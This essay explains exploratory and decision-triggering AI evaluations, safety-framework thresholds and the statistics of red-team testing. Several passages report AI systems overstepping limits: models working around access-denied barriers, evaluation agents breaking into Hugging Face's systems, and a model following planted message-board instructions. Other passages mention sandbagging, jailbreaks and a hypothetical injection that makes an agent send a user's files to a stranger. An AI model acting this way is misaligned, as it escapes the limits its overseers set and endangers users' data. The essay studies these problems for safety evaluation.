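# Exploratory evaluations of AI models, evaluations that trigger decisions, and the cost of mixing them

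## What AI evaluations are and how they came to trigger decisions

To evaluate an AI model, a developer or outside tester gives it a set of tasks, scores its answers or actions by a fixed rule, and reports the result, usually as a number. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these evaluations during development and before release.

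Developers evaluate AI models for different reasons. An exploratory evaluation is meant to find out what a model does or why, and nobody has decided in advance what any particular result will lead to. For a decision-triggering evaluation, the developer decides before seeing the result which outcomes will lead to actions such as adding safeguards, delaying a release or pausing training. A test that suits one purpose can work poorly for the other.

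### The parts of an evaluation

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote 322 questions about virology experiments. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so guessing rarely succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.78%.

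For comparison, SecureBio also gave the test to 36 virologists, whose mean score was 22.1%. A score of 30.8% put an expert at the 78th percentile. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th-percentile expert score.

A model's score depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, and under the plain rule a refusal gets no credit. If OpenAI counts refusals as correct, Astra's score rises to 63.11%. SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version of the model, left out the refused questions, and got 57.8%.

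A model's score also depends on the tools it is given. In a test of biological design, OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 labelled variants of a virus shell, a Python environment and web search, and asked it to predict how well 1,100 other variants would package. The score applies to the model with those resources, and the same model might do much worse without Python.

All of these are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, whereas propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do. In one propensity evaluation, OpenAI gave models simulated office work in which they hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and counted how often they looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Presumably both models could have tried every time, so the gap reflects inclination more than skill.

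The same set of tasks can be used to measure either capability or propensity. ExploitGym has 869 exercises in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and the share it solves measures its capability. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises, planted a second target in the surrounding test equipment, where the model was not supposed to go, and counted attacks on that target to measure propensity. The model Astra showed so little tendency to make such attacks unprompted that OpenAI had to instruct it to make one to test whether a monitor would catch it.

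A capability score also depends on elicitation, the effort that goes into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it once someone prompts it differently or trains it a little further. OpenAI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Refusals alone can change a score a lot. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the expert baseline of 80%, but it scored 90% when refusals were counted as correct. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also runs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

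Scores can also be too high when a model has seen the answers. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 published flaws in a browser engine. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Developers publish results like these in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. It covers refusals, health advice, factual errors, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI amended the card on three dates that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

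### How results became tied to actions

In 2023 developers began to write down what they would do if a model showed particular capabilities. Such a document is generally called a safety framework, and the level of capability or behaviour at which it requires a particular action is called a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, first proposed the idea under the name Responsible Scaling Policies, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges.

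Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in 2026. The early policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous organisms with stricter precautions. The third level, ASL-3, applied to models that would substantially increase the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe. In the passages that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic committed to protecting such models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) well enough that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised strong measures against misuse. If it could not keep these commitments in time, it would pause deployment and development as needed.

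OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed on December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI graded each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories of risk. It could release a model only if the model's score after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework also named critical capability levels, but it left safeguards to be chosen case by case, so a result could trigger a response that no one had specified in advance. By September 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would establish similar frameworks.

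### An if-then commitment, step by step

Karnofsky, who had helped develop these ideas in 2023, named the common pattern and summarized it as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He calls capability X a tripwire. The developer also agrees to delay deployment or development if the mitigations are not ready. His main example moves from a threat to a safeguard.

The threat is that a model could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and a model that supplied it on demand would greatly increase the number of people who could make them.

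Karnofsky derives the tripwire capability from this. A model has it if it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. General knowledge of biology is not enough, because the model would have to guide someone through the work.

Testing for that is hard. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run it, for obvious reasons. Karnofsky lists some substitutes:

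- Participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work, using a harmless organism. This is informative but slow and expensive.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises participants over a chat channel. This reveals nothing about any existing model, but it shows where advice helps most, and testers can turn the transcripts into quicker automated tests.
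- The model answers questions on chemistry or biology. This is cheap, and in 2024 it was the most common approach.

The question sets are useful because answering them is strictly easier than reaching the tripwire. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser, so failure is evidence that the capability is absent. Success is much weaker evidence that the capability is present, because answering questions about a procedure is much easier than guiding a novice through it. A test that is informative mainly when the model fails is a rule-out test. Because such a test is imprecise, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which means that the developer acts when results suggest the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

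The safeguard has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. Both are necessary because users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding wording that gets past its training to refuse, and anyone who holds the weights can undo that training altogether. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear.

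Part of the commitment's appeal is political. People who expect the capability soon can support the commitment because it will bring in safeguards soon, and people who doubt the capability will ever arrive can support it because it would then require little beyond testing. A commitment also gives the people who design evaluations a definite question to answer. But Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of the example, that the commitment's benefits exceed its costs. Whether that is true of a real commitment depends on how serious the threat is and how much the safeguards cost, and evaluations of the model provide only part of that information.

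### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI is revising the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In the summer of 2026, agents running one of the company's cyber evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in response. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, and in September it still judged Astra by the existing definitions, which come from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

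A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework defines both levels for each area it tracks.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, it completes the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. |
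| Cybersecurity | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. | The model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits for them unaided, or it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. |
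| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | The model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or it brings about a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. |

At the High level, OpenAI requires strong security controls in every area. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity, it further requires safeguards against the model's own misaligned actions before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Critical in cybersecurity, is the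 first model at that level.

Because these definitions are not test scores, OpenAI chooses in advance the levels of performance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI (2026) describes the procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. Staff weigh the scores together with expert testing and other evidence to reach a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule out the capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. The trigger is therefore less mechanical than the if-then formula suggests, because people decide whether the condition has been met, using the scores as evidence.

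Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium levels of 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that one could call these levels non-functional, since every model would be at least Low and everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released. It still describes their removal as a loss, because they had helped people think about how capable different models were. This was an exploratory use of a scale meant to trigger decisions. Version 2 still allows for exploratory work through its "Research Categories", which include sandbagging, where a model performs differently on a test than it would under real conditions. Several of these capabilities need further study before OpenAI can measure them rigorously.

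### Both kinds of result in one document

Developers now report the two kinds of evaluation together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes both a set of evaluations that company policy requires and investigations of whether the model flatters users, is capable of sabotage, and can tell when it is being tested.

The Astra card also mixes the two kinds of evaluation. In its biology chapter, OpenAI compares Astra's results on four tests of laboratory skill with scores that it treats as signs of High capability, including 31% on SecureBio's virology questions. Astra passed two of the four thresholds, or three when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, and OpenAI kept the High safeguards in place. In an experiment in the alignment chapter, a model with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of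 runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI is developing such tests to understand how separate agents find and influence one another, and the card doesn't give a rate of engagement at which OpenAI would have held Astra back. Propensity tests can have such a threshold, though. OpenAI also put Astra through what it calls "blocking alignment evaluations" before wider use by its own staff.

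## What makes an evaluation exploratory or decision-triggering

An evaluation triggers a decision when a rule links its result to an action. That rule is not part of the dataset, so the same questions can be used for either kind of evaluation. When OpenAI tested Astra on SecureBio's virology questions, it had already decided which score would count as a sign of High capability, so the test was part of a decision. If a biologist gave the same questions to Astra and nine other models just to see which laboratory problems they still get wrong, the evaluation would be exploratory, even with the same scoring rule and the same score for Astra.

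An evaluation is decision-triggering if, before anyone sees the result, the developer fixes a rule for what it will do in response to each possible result, and at least two possible results lead to different actions. It is exploratory if no such rule exists when the testers run it. If the developer works out what to do only after reading the result, the evaluation was exploratory, even though a decision followed. An evaluation is also not decision-triggering if every possible result leads to release, however formal the test.

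The rule can leave room for judgement, as OpenAI's does. The result that triggers action is a finding of High or Critical rather than a single score, but the framework still sets out beforehand what follows from that finding. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) points out that engineers may treat a result as a signal about the model's behaviour while governance staff treat it as evidence about a threshold, so a single run can serve both purposes.

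Developers also run the same test at different times for different purposes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry body's member companies run tests on the schedule their safety frameworks require, and may run more outside it to check their assumptions about how an attack would unfold. In a human uplift study, for example, novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. The result can determine whether the company needs safeguards if the study is one the framework requires. An additional study might show that a step experts thought difficult is easy, but the company hasn't promised any particular response to that finding.

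### Older versions of the distinction

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo traces the distinction to Michael Scriven, a philosopher who wrote about evaluating school curricula. In 1967 Scriven separated formative evaluation, which people run during development to improve a programme, from summative evaluation, which they run at the end to judge whether it works. Scriven defined the two by their purpose, which affects how good the measurement has to be. A teacher revising a course mainly needs to know whether the changes are helping, while a school board deciding whether to keep the course needs to know how good it is.

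Summative evaluation doesn't require a rule chosen in advance, though. The board can read the final report before considering what to do. A team in the middle of development can commit to undoing any change that lowers a score by two points, which would make its test both formative and decision-triggering.

Statisticians distinguish exploratory from confirmatory data analysis, and John Tukey did the most to establish the terms. In exploratory analysis, a researcher looks through data for patterns that nobody predicted. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher states a hypothesis and a way of testing it before looking. The order matters because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some that look striking by chance. If a researcher makes 100 comparisons in which there is no real effect, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test. The data that suggested a hypothesis therefore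 can't serve as an independent check on it. Machine learning developers use held-out tests for the same reason, keeping the test items out of both training and the choice between versions of a model. Confirmatory analysis resembles a decision-triggering evaluation in that the test is set before anyone sees the results, but a researcher can confirm a hypothesis and publish it without anyone having to act.

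Drug companies have to combine the timing with a decision, because regulators approve or reject their products. In 1997 the pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner published "Learning versus confirming in clinical drug development", which treated learning and confirming as parts of one programme that call for different studies. A learning trial estimates a quantity, such as how patients' responses change with the dose. A confirming trial answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drug beats a placebo at the chosen dose. Patterson (2010), in *Experiences with Learning and Confirming in Drug and Biological Development*, reports that after the article companies aimed their early trials more at learning, meaning establishing proof of concept, before confirming.

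Some pharmacologists would change the second half of that programme. Maloney (2017), in *A New Paradigm. “Learn – Learn More”*, starts from Sheiner's distinction but argues that the ultimate goal should be a precise estimate of how dose and exposure affect both benefit and harm. A regulator could then presumably base its decision on how benefit and harm vary with dose, instead of on one pass-or-fail result. The AI equivalent would be a developer that bases its decision on an estimate of how much a model helps an attacker, without setting a single score to pass.

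### Compass and certificate

Koyejo applies Scriven's distinction to a familiar argument about benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Policy researchers complain that a benchmark score is almost no help in judging whether a model is fit for use. Machine-learning researchers reply that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, because they have different uses in mind. People can use a benchmark as a compass, to find out whether a new model is better than the old one, or as a certificate, to find out whether a model is good enough, or safe enough, to allow.

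Koyejo sorts the uses of a score by who acts on it and by whether they read it as a direction or a level.

| Who acts on the score | Relative score (a direction) | Absolute score (a level) |
|---|---|---|
| The team building the model | Formative use: is the model improving? | An internal pass-or-fail gate |
| An outside decision-maker | A ranking read as a verdict | Summative use: is the model safe to allow? |

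Purpose defines whether a use is formative or summative. The two uses tend to fall on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, but the axes are only the usual signs of purpose. Koyejo worries about "migration", a failure in which people move a number into another cell without the evidence that its new use requires.

Decision-triggering evaluations can fall anywhere in this grid. OpenAI's thresholds are an internal gate, because its own staff act on an absolute level. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments". If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new model is acceptable too. Here the builder acts on a relative score, which is the formative corner of the grid, but a release depends on it. The comparison can support a release because the developer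 has already judged the older model by some other means.

#### A fresh test of old image classifiers

Koyejo's main evidence that a benchmark can be a poor certificate and a good compass comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They gathered new photographs from the same website and a similar period, had online workers check the labels using the original instructions, and ran existing models on the resulting 10,000 images.

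Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both sets, and the few swaps at the top were between models that had been less than a point apart. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

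A buyer who required 75% accuracy would have accepted the best model based on the old images and rejected it based on the new ones, but a researcher comparing two models would usually have reached the same conclusion about which was better with either set.

The drop may have occurred because researchers had tuned their models to the old test. Recht and colleagues divide it into an adaptivity gap from such tuning, a distribution gap from differences between the two populations of images, and random sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for only about one point. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones. If tuning explained most of the rest of the drop, they should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to adapt to the test.

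The remaining explanation was the choice of images. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs and checked the labels in each by hand. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they chose the images that workers had most often matched to the label, and 11.8 points lower when they reproduced the original mix of easy and hard images as closely as they could. Few people who quote an ImageNet score would know about this choice, yet it changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

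The study is limited evidence for the compass. Koyejo treats it as proof that the ranking of models can survive a new test, and doesn't claim that it always will. The new test was a fresh, harder sample of the same task. The ranking may not hold if some developers train towards a test more than others do, if test items leak into training data, or if most scores bunch near the top. Recht and colleagues also can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new test by about the same amount. The models were image classifiers, which do a far narrower job than today's language models.

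#### What people do with scores at work

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure. Koyejo co-authored the study, so it isn't independent of his essay.

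In research, a higher benchmark score was generally enough. One team leader said that authors can't publish a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark. In product work, a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark, and a research scientist got nervous when colleagues called a model launchable based on one. An engineer compared a benchmark to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

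Hardy and colleagues found that low scores mattered more than high ones. A sharp drop could stop a launch, but a good score didn't guarantee one. Karnofsky's rule-out test is also more informative when the model fails, but failure has the opposite consequence. A model that fails a test of usefulness may never reach users, whereas one that fails a test of dangerous capability is easier to clear for release. Hardy and colleagues' study had nineteen participants, some of whom joined on another participant's recommendation, so it can't establish how common these habits are, but it does show that people in different jobs use the same kind of number differently.

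### Distinctions that cut across this one

Capability tests and propensity tests can each be exploratory or decision-triggering, although the best-known thresholds concern capabilities. OpenAI runs propensity tests of both kinds. Its blocking alignment evaluations trigger decisions, while its simulated message board is exploratory. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has proposed a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, so that capability would no longer be the only trigger.

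**Internal and external testing.** Both outside organisations and a developer's own staff can run a test out of curiosity, or because the developer has agreed to act on the result. Koyejo's grid has a row for outsiders, but it concerns who acts on a score, and they may not be the people who ran the test. For example, SecureBio tested a version of Astra before its release, but OpenAI decided what Astra's capabilities required.

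**Public and private tests.** Testers often keep questions secret so that models can't train on them, which is useful for both research and decisions. A public benchmark can also trigger decisions. If reviewers really do reject every paper that fails to beat one, they are following a rule set in advance, although the rule applies to the paper rather than the model. Koyejo lists public versus private benchmarks, and first-party versus third-party evaluation, among the new names people are using as they rediscover Scriven's distinction.

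### Hard cases

#### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, devised the time horizon at METR to track progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. They assembled 170 tasks, from one-second choices to software projects of up to 30 hours, and timed people on most of them. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

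p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. This horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Across all the models, it doubled about every seven months.

The time-horizon measure is exploratory by design and is meant to show the direction of progress. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for their length raise every model's horizon together. In a later note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A developer that had promised new safeguards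 at a four-hour horizon would not know whether Opus 4.5 had reached that threshold.

Even the estimated growth rate of time horizons has changed. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a LessWrong post, reports that a revised task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and raised Opus 4.5's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, objects that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR also found an unintended penalty term in its curve-fitting and corrected it in March 2026.

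Even so, METR used the horizon to assess the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and extrapolated the trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions. It concluded that, if the trend held, further development would pose a low risk of the kinds it considered, including AI speeding up AI research, but it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. METR also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on information from OpenAI about the model's training.

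In this case, the horizon informed a judgement but did not trigger an action. The evaluation would have been decision-triggering if OpenAI had said in advance that a horizon of, say, 40 hours required stronger security. The forecast also depends heavily on how fast the horizon doubles. In six months, a horizon of 350 minutes would grow to about ten and a half hours if it doubled every seven months, and to about 15 hours if it doubled every 131 days.

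#### A line that changes only a label

OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o could change people's opinions and preregistered the thresholds between Low and Medium risk. Samadi recounts that the model's speech stayed in the Low range, while its text "marginally" crossed into Medium. But OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the company to release a model at either level, so the Medium result changed the label on the system card but not the release decision.

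In the notation above, d(Low) and d(Medium) were the same action, so the experiment wasn't decision-triggering at the boundary between Low and Medium. It was still confirmatory there in the statistician's sense, since OpenAI had decided in advance how to interpret the result. The experiment was decision-triggering at the boundary between Medium and High, because OpenAI could not release a model that remained High after safeguards. One experiment can therefore be decision-triggering at one boundary and only descriptive at another.

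#### A surprise that delays a release

Red-teamers attack a model as a hostile user might, looking for failures that nobody has listed. If they found a message a week before release that made an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, the company might postpone the launch. The test would still be exploratory, because the company chose its response only after seeing the result. One product researcher told Hardy and colleagues about a milder case. Sometimes a score fell unexpectedly, the team traced the drop to a mistake or an overly aggressive change, and they rushed to substitute another version of the model before release.

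An exploratory evaluation can become decision-triggering after a surprising result. If the company announces that it will launch the model once an attack fails in 99 of 100 attempts, the next run of that attack is decision-triggering.

A test is harder to classify if the company has made a broad promise in advance, such as to release only models whose risks are acceptable. The surprise then falls under an existing rule, but the rule doesn't specify which findings would make a risk unacceptable, so the company has to decide that after seeing the evidence. The test is less decision-triggering the more the company leaves undecided until then.

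### Open-ended tests and preset tiers in the EU's code

European guidance combines a broad promise of this kind with more specific rules. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models.

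Measure 3.2 requires signatories to do open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, capability limits and emergent properties, but it attaches no action to any particular finding. A separate measure, 4.1, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. Their safety frameworks must also describe, at a high level, the mitigations each tier would require.

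Measure 4.2 then allows a developer to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and consider all its risk analysis, including the open-ended tests. An unexpected red-team finding can therefore stop a release under the Code even if it doesn't correspond to any tier.

The Code's "trigger points" are instead occasions for running a lighter test, such as reaching a certain amount of training computation. Developers set them before they have any result. A worrying result may then lead to a fuller assessment. METR's (2025) template for a safety framework also lists trigger points separately from open-ended testing.

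A developer that wants to use an established benchmark to set a tier first has to show that the benchmark's scores are related to the relevant risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the EU's rules address. To measure the gap, they used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and propensities that concern regulators.

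## How much error each kind can tolerate

A benchmark that is only loosely related to a risk can be good enough for research. If its score misleads a researcher, they usually just lose some time, and a later experiment may expose the mistake. But a developer that releases a dangerous model because of the same score may not be able to undo the harm. When the potential harm is very large, a developer should often add safeguards even if the evidence of danger is weak.

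### When to act on weak evidence

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to add safeguards to a model, and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous without them. If the developer adds safeguards to a harmless model, it wastes an amount C on engineering, delay and refusals that annoy legitimate users. If it leaves them off a dangerous model, it causes an avoidable loss L. The expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C with safeguards and p × L without them, so the developer should add them when

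p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 99, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

Doctors have the same rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two formulas are identical if L replaces B and C replaces H.

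When the threshold is low, a trigger can be right to fire even if the model is probably harmless. If 5 in every 1,000 models of some type are dangerous, and a quick test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, it will flag 4 dangerous models and 199 harmless ones. A flagged model then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. That is too low for a researcher to publish a claim that the model is dangerous, but it is above the 1% threshold, so the developer should add the safeguards. If the response were a pause costing ten times as much, the threshold would be about 9%, and the same flag wouldn't justify it.

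Nobody knows C, L or p very well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that developers should derive thresholds for misuse from expected harm and proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers. For biological weapons, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage are a key missing input.

The medical rule also assumes that no further test is available. A developer can often run another, and should if the result could change the decision and waiting would do little harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so people who agree about the evidence can still reasonably choose different thresholds.

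An exploratory evaluation has no C or L to compare, because no action depends on the result. How much error it can tolerate depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher needs very little evidence to pursue a hunch for another afternoon, and much more to publish a finding.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A developer can rule a danger out with a test that any dangerous model would pass, because a model that fails it isn't dangerous. Ruling a danger in requires a test that only dangerous models would pass. Question sets such as SecureBio's virology test are mainly useful for ruling out, for the reasons Karnofsky gives. Once models routinely pass such a test, it can no longer rule out the danger.

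In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, asked for tests that could rule risks in, meaning that strong performance would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It expected this to require harder and more relevant tasks, determined attempts to find the most a model can do, testing after release, and close work with domain experts. The tasks would probably have to challenge world-class experts and take them days.

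The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to rule out a threat. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that stops most people from carrying out an attack, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model can supply it. If it can't, and the experts chose the right skill, the obstacle remains. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a long sequence of steps from an attack, with and without the model. Testers don't have to assume which skill is the obstacle, but they must make the simulation realistic and recruit enough people to detect a difference.

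Ruling out danger becomes harder as L grows. Suppose a developer thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and its threshold for acting is 1%. If the model fails the test, that result has to reduce the odds of danger from 1:1 to 1:99. Even if every harmless model fails, this requires at least 99 of every 100 dangerous models to pass. The developer needs far less evidence to add safeguards, because being unable to rule out the danger is enough. OpenAI gave this reason for treating some of its models as High.

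### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers ask a model to perform a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. Its true success rate, q, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

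q ≈ 3/n

For 60 attempts the limit is about 5%. That may be reassuring if an attacker gets one try, but at a 5% success rate, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how easily a bad model can get a clean result. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 has about a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Testers would need about 3,000 requests to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100.

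Kaur then accounts for how bad each kind of error is. If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts out thinking the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, a clean result would have to shift the odds a hundredfold to justify release. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 clean answers. At an unsafe rate of 0.1% it takes 9,204, and at 0.01% it takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 questions.

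A single harmful answer can also be less alarming than it looks. If the question is whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

These calculations assume independent attempts, but testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. If the 60 failures came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 32 independent attempts, and the upper limit would rise from 5% to roughly 9%. A conversation in which an expert sends a model 100 messages, each based on its last reply, counts as one attempt.

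### Why more attempts may not help

The bound applies to the model as the testers ran it, on the tasks they chose. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A larger trial can still miss side effects if nobody asks the patients about them.

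Weak elicitation can produce a large error. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work into steps). With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that a failed test doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do. Adding thousands of test items with the original scaffold would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been far too low.

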